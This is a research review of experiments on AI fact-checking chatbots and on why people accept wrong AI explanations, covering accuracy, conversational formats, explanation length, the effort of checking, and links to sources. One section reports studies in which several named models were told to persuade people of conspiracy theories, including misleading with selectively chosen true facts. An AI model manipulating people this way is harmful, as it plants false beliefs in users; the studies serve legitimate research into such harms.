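Suppose the chatbot correctly judged 86% of true headlines and 89% of false ones, and gave the wrong verdict on the rest. At that accuracy, the changes in trust from the table would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by roughly 1.3 points in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second.

If the chatbot had given the same mix of right, wrong and unsure verdicts as ChatGPT did in 2023, the gap would have grown by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. Accuracy could therefore explain 40% to 80% of the improvement, but trust would still have moved in the right direction overall.

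Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from false headlines that the AI correctly called false. These verdicts lowered trust by about 0.8 points in the newer study but did not reduce belief in the older one. Differences in how the studies measured people's views may partly explain this. Someone who already doubts a headline and comes to doubt it more might lower their trust rating from 2 to 1, but would answer "no" both times when asked whether they believe it.

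#### Search and recent headlines

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of search on accuracy more clearly. The researchers tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, which sorts claims into six categories from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models using macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight.

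Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. When the researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles, including the verdicts, the best score was 0.90. Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited sources, did worse with search than without it.

The search versions of GPT-4o and its smaller variant linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers, so part of the gain from search came from finding an existing human fact-check. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better without relying on existing fact-checks.

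He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbot to consult such sites, so it could often look up the answer, even though the headlines were less than six months old. It may be less accurate on new stories that no fact-checker has covered yet.

#### Conversation compared with fixed text

Each of the two headline experiments used only one format for its AI fact-checks, so neither shows whether conversation itself made a difference. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared formats among about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The misinformation consisted of real photographs with false captions. People received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot that asked them questions before giving its verdict,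 or no fact-check.

Compared with no fact-check, the chatbot improved discernment by 0.097 standard deviations (p = 0.023). The written explanation improved it by 0.042 and the links by 0.019, but neither effect was statistically significant. The difference between the chatbot and the written explanation could be due to chance. All three formats reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same amount, 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations.

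*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for conversation. The researchers ran one experiment shortly after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed data from 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held some conspiratorial belief about the event. Participants discussed their theory with an AI, read a list of 15 facts about the event, or chatted with an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

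In the first experiment, the conversations about the theory lowered belief in it by 5.6 points more than the list did, on a 100-point scale. In the second, the difference was 6.5 points. The list lowered belief by only about one point compared with the chat about pets.

However, everyone in a given experiment read the same list, which may not have addressed their particular theory. The AI responded to each person's own reasons in conversations that averaged about seven minutes. In the experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, the written explanation did address the exact claim, and the conversation added little. This suggests that addressing a person's specific belief matters more than having a conversation, although neither study tested the two separately.

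#### What remains after the conversation

In the study by Jaidka and colleagues, the chatbot's small advantage was gone a week later. Compared with the control group, people who had used the chatbot lost about 0.10 points of discernment on a five-point scale, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09).

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over a month. Talking to an AI about news items improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the AI was 15.3% lower than at the start.

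The researchers had removed the six items that the AI misclassified in testing, so the AI didn't cause the decline by misleading people. But all 67 participants used the AI, so fatigue or differences between the news items could also explain it. The results give little reason to think that people learn to fact-check for themselves by talking to a chatbot.

#### No untreated group

He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after the chatbot's answer. They had no group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so some of the change could come from people being asked again or guessing what the researchers expected.

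Rating the headlines a second time can't explain most of the result, because the change depended on the verdict. In the two experiments, the change in trust in true headlines was 1.9 and 2.1 points more positive after a right verdict than after a wrong one. Any change that affected all ratings equally would cancel out in this comparison. But the researchers did not randomly assign the verdicts, so some of the difference could still come from differences between the headlines the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

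Participants in the newer study also had to ask a question before they could rate a headline again, which made them engage with the fact-check. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people could ignore the fact-check below the headline. The newer study is therefore a better guide to how people respond when they consult a chatbot with web search. The older one is more relevant to platforms that show people fact-checks they did not ask for.

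### Whether conversation favours the truth

In both headline experiments, the AI's wrong verdicts were mistakes. Other experiments tested what happens when an AI tries to mislead people, including the one described earlier, in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment and two similar ones, with 2,724 American participants in total. Costello and colleagues later added a fourth experiment with 1,272 people and newer models. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

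| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was free to use false claims, arguing against a theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more among people the AI had tried to mislead.

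The truth did have an advantage in two other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it.

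After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. People may be more cautious about what they post because sharing something false could harm their reputation.

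#### What reduced the harm

**Correcting the false claims** reversed the effect. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers measured this drop immediately afterwards, and people misled by a chatbot in everyday life may never receive a correction.

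GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually refused to mislead people. When told to promote the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations.

**Telling the AI to use only accurate claims** reduced its ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds and did not significantly weaken its arguments against one. The instruction also cut clearly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% of the claims it made when promoting a theory. In about 15% of these conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory and often argued against it.

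When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under this instruction, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An explanation can therefore support a wrong verdict even if every sentence is accurate, and checking only the individual facts will not reveal the error.

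## Why readers accept wrong explanations

Giving reasons for a wrong verdict can make it more believable, as Danry and colleagues found for news headlines. Researchers have proposed several causes. An explanation may persuade readers whatever its content, because they accept any reason or mistake a long, fluent answer for an accurate one. Readers may also miss the mistake because checking takes effort or because the explanation gives them nothing they can check. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than fact-checking, and much of it predates current models.

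### Any reason may be enough

The idea that people will accept any reason comes from an experiment at a copying machine. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter ask 120 people who were about to make copies whether the experimenter could go first. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

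| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues think people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when they are given a reason. They notice that there is a reason but don't take in what it is. When the favour is large, they start paying attention, and an empty reason no longer persuades them. By analogy, someone reading a fact-check might notice only that the verdict comes with reasons.

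This experiment varied how long people would have to wait if they agreed. Epstein and colleagues describe it as showing that higher stakes remove the effect of uninformative explanations. But agreeing with a fact-check has no immediate consequence for the reader, even when the claim is about something serious like a medicine. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that people will read explanations more critically just because the topic is important.

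The evidence is also thin, because each percentage for small favours comes from only 15 or 16 people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point advantage of an empty reason over no reason has a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that this advantage disappears for large favours is even weaker, since the difference between the effects for small and large favours is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

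In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) ran three more studies at copying machines and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they evidently paid attention to the reason. Folkes used different wording from the original, so these weren't exact replications. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular version of their finding.

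#### Empty explanations from AI systems

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They divided 30 people into three groups of ten, which saw either no explanations, empty explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", or real explanations. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

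Participants were choosing meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. However, the supposedly empty explanation here included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

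Other experiments count against the idea that any explanation, even a bad one, makes people trust an AI more. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-classification task underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.

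Research with newer models has not settled why readers accept wrong explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence because they added text, regardless of what the text said. But the "readers" in these experiments were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not apply to people. The paper also cites two 2025 studies by Shymanski and colleagues in which human users found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. But people can be satisfied with an explanation without adopting the answer.

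### Agreement whether the AI is right or wrong

An explanation's content can also persuade readers by drawing their attention to whatever supports the AI's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If the AI calls the review positive and highlights the opening, a reader may stop before reaching the criticism.

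Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% accurate on the logic questions, about the same as people working alone. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. Each group had about 100 people per task.

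Explanations did not significantly change average accuracy on any task. People judged 89% of beer reviews correctly without explanations and 88% with them. But for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. One of the researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions, using a test-preparation book for the right answers and making up supporting arguments for the wrong ones. A short argument can therefore mislead people even when no AI wrote it.

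Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole reason. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer, and larger bonuses only if they beat the AI's accuracy on the reviews. They also learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly.

The main weakness of this account is that it doesn't fully explain what it describes. Some readers may accept any argument that sounds reasonable, while others may weigh the evidence sensibly but see only one side of it. Both groups would agree more often with an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

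#### Newer tests

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations increase agreement equally for correct and incorrect advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Despite the students' medical training, the explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad. With effects of this size, explanations improve average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time.

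Palod and colleagues found a less even effect with answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose less, from about 53% to 58% (estimated from the published scores). The larger increase for right answers suggests that readers got some useful information from the explanations, but each group had only 25 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

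iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes another study in which people who evaluated cases made better decisions with bare AI recommendations than without them. Adding a written explanation made them follow the AI more, but their decisions did not improve.

### Length and fluency

People may take a long answer from an AI as a sign that it is reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions. Participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, estimated the probability that each answer was right.

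In the main experiment on length, 179 people saw answers in three forms. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The third form had about nine words and gave the answer and the AI's stated confidence, but no reasons. The researchers varied the stated confidence separately from the length.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% without reasons, where 50% is guessing. The analysis found moderate evidence of no difference between these figures.

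With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored only about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at about 75% to 78%. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations included little of that information.

Long explanations usually contain more reasons as well as more words, so people in this experiment might have been responding to the extra reasons. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to pad an explanation with words that add nothing. Another limitation is that the experiment measured confidence in the AI's answer, which doesn't always lead people to adopt it. In the multiple-choice experiments, however, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time.

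Palod and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek R1. Some participants saw the full text the model produced while working on a problem, and others saw a summary. People accepted 76% of right answers with the full text and 65% with the summary. For wrong answers, the estimated figures are 55% and 52%. If length alone were persuasive, the full text should have increased acceptance of wrong answers about as much as right ones. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, but the groups are again too small to rule out an effect of length alone.

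There is less direct evidence about fluency, which Steyvers and colleagues didn't vary. In human writing, a confused paragraph may be a useful warning that the author doesn't understand the subject. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so readers who rely on that warning will seldom get it from an AI.

Training may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models give detailed explanations by default because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer detail. If longer explanations raise readers' confidence without improving their judgement, this training will favour explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

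### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem alone, many will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

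A simple formula captures the argument. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal the error, B the value of avoiding it and C the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

q × d × B > C.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 90% of errors, and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 9 cents of effort (0.2 × 0.9 × 50). If a correct answer earns only one cent, checking is worth less than a fifth of a cent. If the reward stays at 50 cents but the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth 2.25 cents, so people should check a more accurate AI less.

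#### Mazes of different sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path to its chosen exit. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In easy and medium mazes, people who saw the path followed wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the chosen exit. In hard mazes, people who saw the path followed wrong answers less often. Solving a large maze alone takes a lot of work, so tracing a given path saves much more effort there than in a small one.

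The benefit disappeared when the explanation was harder to use. When the AI wrote out its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong answers more often than with a highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. A small exploratory study instead made the error obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

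In hard mazes, people also followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people gave up more of their potential reward to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read. That study measured how much people value an explanation separately from how often they follow the AI.

The results also count against the idea that any reason is enough to make people accept a wrong answer. The written directions were long and came with every answer, but people were no more likely to follow a wrong answer with them than without them. A list of turns isn't much like a paragraph of argument, though, so prose might still persuade them.

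#### How far the mazes apply

The strongest objection is that these explanations were unusually easy to check. A wrong path through a maze always crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error without outside knowledge. Wrong fact-checks often contain no error that readers can find this way. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check.

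The account can also fit almost any result unless researchers measure in advance how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations did not help in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because the reviews were easy to judge without them and the arguments about the logic questions were hard to follow. That may be right, but they made the suggestion after seeing the results.

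Si and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. As it predicts, many participants apparently didn't check closely, but those who spent longer on the explanations did no better.

### Explanations that cannot be checked

Even careful readers can't find an error from an explanation that contains nothing to reveal it. This is why Fok and Weld's main test of whether an explanation is useful is whether it helps readers verify the AI's answer. They think it matters little whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer, because a truthful explanation may not help readers check the answer, and made-up reasoning sometimes can.

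In support, Fok and Weld list results from 29 earlier tasks. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing just the AI's answer and confidence had the same benefit.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known. Someone else might classify them differently, especially since Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree. Five successes are also too few to show that verification caused the improvement.

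Their account adds two distinctions. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so readers get no warning from the explanation. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and readers who spot the bad reason may then reject the answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is impossible, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, finding an error in a fact-check often removes a reason to believe the verdict without showing whether the claim is true.

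Fok and Weld focus mainly on d in the formula, and Vasconcelos and colleagues on C and B. If d is close to zero, even a large reward won't make rereading the explanation worthwhile.

### When the source is out of sight

In Si and colleagues' experiment, for example, ChatGPT argued for a false claim about Joe Torre's ranking. A reader who saw only this argument and the verdict "true" could not check the argument against the Wikipedia article it cites.

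Rereading the AI's argument is easy but almost useless for catching a mistake, because the mistake doesn't show in the text. The reader can confirm that the verdict follows from the reasons, but not that the reasons are true.

Fok and Weld say a quoted passage from a trusted source can be enough to verify a simple fact. In their example, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a biography. The argument about Torre looks similar because it names Wikipedia, but the reader has only the AI's account of the article, so trusting Wikipedia is no reason to trust the ranking.

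Looking up the article would reveal the error, so d would be close to 1, but it takes time. Si and colleagues' participants took about two and a half minutes per claim to read the retrieved passages. If the AI is wrong 22% of the time, as ChatGPT was in that experiment, a check of that length is worthwhile only for someone who would spend 11 minutes to avoid one mistake (2.5/0.22). If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they would have to be willing to spend 50 minutes. Few people care that much about Torre's ranking, so it is sensible for most of them to accept the verdict.

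Si and colleagues had also told participants not to search the web. Greater effort or a larger bonus could not have helped participants much unless they already knew the ranking, so it would be unfair to blame their mistakes on laziness.

A sensible reader still shouldn't become more confident because of the argument. If the AI can write an equally good explanation for a right verdict and a wrong one, the explanation is no evidence about which it is. By Bayes' rule,

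odds that the verdict is right after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such an explanation if right / chance of such an explanation if wrong).

If an AI is equally likely to produce a given explanation whether its verdict is right or wrong, the explanation doesn't change the odds that the verdict is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reader should be 80% confident in the verdict both before and after reading the explanation. A reader who becomes more confident is treating the explanation as evidence when it isn't.

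### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts based on effort and verification explain why readers miss errors, but not why adding reasons would make a wrong verdict more convincing than the verdict alone. By these accounts, a reader who doesn't or can't check an explanation should do about as well as someone who sees only the verdict, as happened with the written directions in the maze studies.

Explanations have done more harm than that when the answers were in prose. This happened in Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines and in Kim and colleagues' preregistered experiment, in which 308 people saw ChatGPT's and Perplexity AI's answers to difficult factual questions. Something about the explanations must have persuaded people. Explanations may also lead people to check less by making them think the AI is less likely to be wrong.

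Kim and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the content of an explanation matters, and not just its presence. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers were inconsistent, and the AI had produced the inconsistencies naturally, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Danry and colleagues' results on logical validity also suggest that content matters.

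A stronger test of the empty-reason effect would show people the same wrong verdict alone, with an empty reason, or with a specific but false reason. If the empty reason persuaded people as much as the specific one, the persuasion would come from the presence of a reason, not its content. Varying the length of the empty reasons would separate the effect of length from that of content. The studies by Eiband and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues each include part of this design, but neither tests fact-checks.

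If readers miss errors because they don't bother to look, paying them more should help whenever the error is visible in the explanation. It should help much less when the explanation misstates a source they can't open, because extra effort won't let them check it. The maze studies confirmed the first prediction for hard mazes, where the error was always on the screen. Testing the second would require varying both the reward and whether readers can detect the error, ideally with explanations from a current model.

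## Showing evidence and sources beside the explanation

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, wrong explanations still misled many of the 16 people who also had the retrieved passages. If explanations are useful only when people can check them, as Fok and Weld argue, showing readers the sources should help them reject wrong ones. Two larger experiments have since given readers the evidence, one as web links and the other as short documents built into the page.

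### Asking a chatbot for its sources

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) while thinking aloud. Each person had three questions, which made 48 answers in total. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, people's final answer agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13. (In the remaining case, ChatGPT gave no answer.)

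People then answered the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. Only 3 of 47 answers changed, all from wrong to right. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the extra conversation more often made people surer of their answers than changed them.

Checking sources was more useful. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT gave a wrong one. They had checked sources in 7 of these. One person had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the person noticed only after looking at the sources. But people still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

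### Links beside the answer

In the preregistered experiment that followed, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions that each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

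ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. The researchers found that the linked pages were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. A link beside a wrong answer could therefore lead readers to facts showing it was wrong.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
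|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often what people already believed. Some of the agreement in the bottom row is therefore not reliance on the AI. The comparisons across each row are more informative than the individual percentages.

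Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 8.8 percentage points and with wrong answers by 6.7, averaged over answers with and without links. Links raised agreement with right answers by 4.0 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8.0. When answers had no explanation, the effects of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), although the rise for right answers was not significant on its own.

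Links did not stop explanations from misleading people. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised agreement by 4.6 points without links and by 8.7 points with them. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that links make readers more resistant to a wrong explanation. Links seem to have lowered agreement with wrong answers while explanations raised it, so people shown both agreed with wrong answers about as often as people shown neither.

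#### Which combination is best

People did best with links alone when Theta was wrong, and with both links and an explanation when it was right. By the earlier break-even formula, adding an explanation to the links improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. An explanation alone beats links alone only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time, close to the thresholds of 70% to 74% for explanations and passages.

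For an AI that is right 95% of the time, these figures give an average accuracy of 77% with both an explanation and links, 75% with the explanation alone, 71% with links alone and 65% with the bare answer. Adding links to an explanation doesn't lower accuracy at any level of AI performance, since people with both did at least as well in each row as people with the explanation alone.

Adding an explanation and links to a wrong answer made people more confident, though more than three-quarters of them were wrong either way. They rated their confidence at 5.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 after a wrong answer alone. They also became less curious: 26% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 65% after a wrong answer alone.

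#### Explanations that contradict themselves

In one of the three self-contradictory explanations mentioned earlier, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. In another, it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

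People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% when the explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, they agreed with 73.2%. The contradictions therefore removed the harm of adding an explanation, but the 3.5-point difference between self-contradictory explanations and no explanation could be due to chance.

The average increase of 6.7 points seems to understate the danger of a well-made explanation, since consistent explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about 10 points. Contradictions are also a limited safeguard, because 7 in 10 readers accepted the wrong answer even when the same paragraph contained the figures that refuted it.

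### Few people opened a source

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. People opened a link for 26% of the answers that came with links. They did so slightly less often when there was also an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

People may overestimate how much they check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most said they verify a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting its sources. In interviews, people called sources very important but complained about the effort of checking them. In a further experiment with 5,151 people, showing sources or the AI's confidence had only a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, and this effect disappeared once they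 learned whether the answer was right.

It is not obvious why the links helped if people left three-quarters of them unopened. The table breaks down accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment by what participants did.

| | No links shown | Links shown, none opened | Links shown, at least one opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| AI wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

When the answer was wrong, links raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Taken at face value, about 4.4 of those points came from the quarter of cases where people opened a link, and 3.5 from the cases where they didn't.

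One possible reason for the second part is that links look credible. Many participants said they trusted answers with links more, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta because an answer had none. Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit of links in this experiment may have come more from the sources' reputation than from their content. But credibility should also make wrong answers more convincing, whereas people agreed with wrong answers less often when there were links.

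Kim and colleagues suggest that links may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking. The timings offer little support for this among people who didn't open a link. They spent an average of 1.08 minutes on a question, compared with 1.02 minutes when there were no links. People who opened one spent 2.11 minutes.

The rest of the benefit, a 4.7-point gap between unopened links and no links, may not be real. It is within the margin of error, and it could also reflect who opened the links, since people chose whether to open them. If people who already knew the answer didn't open any, the group with unopened links would look more accurate even if the links had no effect on them.

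The same problem affects the larger gap for people who opened a link, since they may have been more careful or already had doubts. But 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources, so reading the sources probably caused some of the gap. Even so, people who opened a link beside a wrong answer accepted that answer 63% of the time. The links led to whole web pages, such as a table of world populations, and people had to find the relevant fact and apply it themselves.

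These links were also good. Kim and colleagues point out that AI search tools often cite pages that don't support their statements, and sometimes invent sources. A reader who never opens such links gets the added confidence without any protection against errors.

### Evidence one click away

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already checked. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes on the same page to read short extracts from the documents the system had used. The researchers removed the names of the sources but told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable.

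The system was Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized language model, and its verdict was right for four claims and wrong for four. The researchers also balanced its certainty, so that high and low percentages were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups:

- **Verdict explanation:** reasons for the verdict, with quotations from the two documents.
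- **Uncertainty explanation:** reasons for the system's level of certainty, listing the places where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted.
- **No explanation:** a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They did not judge whether the claim was true.

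| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the explanations did not significantly change how often they used either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, reports a separate test for the wrong verdicts (p = 0.307).

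All but three people opened at least one document, and people said they based their decision on the evidence in 68% of cases, more than on anything else. But those who had an explanation were more than 25 percentage points less likely to open all the evidence. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this drop is good reason to think that people partly rely on an explanation instead of opening the documents behind it.

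That could be dangerous unless the explanation quotes the important sentences. In one case, the system wrongly judged, with 73% certainty, that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The verdict explanation quoted a document as stating that "the vast majority of brands" use plastic, and concluded that exposure was nearly universal. It left out the words "not all tea bags", which readers would have found if they had opened the document. The uncertainty explanation quoted those words as a reason for the system to be less sure.

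#### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

Warren and colleagues expected uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. The group that read them relied on wrong verdicts least often, 7.4 points less than the group that read verdict explanations, but it also relied on correct verdicts 4.7 points less. Neither difference was significant, and the pattern looks more like general caution than better judgement.

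The poor quality of these explanations may have limited their effect. The researchers used a program to find pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that influenced the model's certainty, then had the model describe each pair's effect. Some pairs meant little. For the false claim that a windmill could never generate the energy invested in building it, one stated reason for doubt was that "expended to" in a document matches "invested in building" in the claim. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

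Other participants used the explanations as the researchers had hoped. Some said that reading an explanation next to the evidence let them see where the AI had gone wrong. Readers need both to do this, because the explanation shows how the system interpreted the document and they have to check that interpretation against the document itself.

### Why the two studies differ

In one experiment, explanations made people accept more wrong answers, and most people ignored the sources. In the other, explanations had no significant effect, and nearly everyone opened the evidence. Several differences in design could account for the contrasting results.

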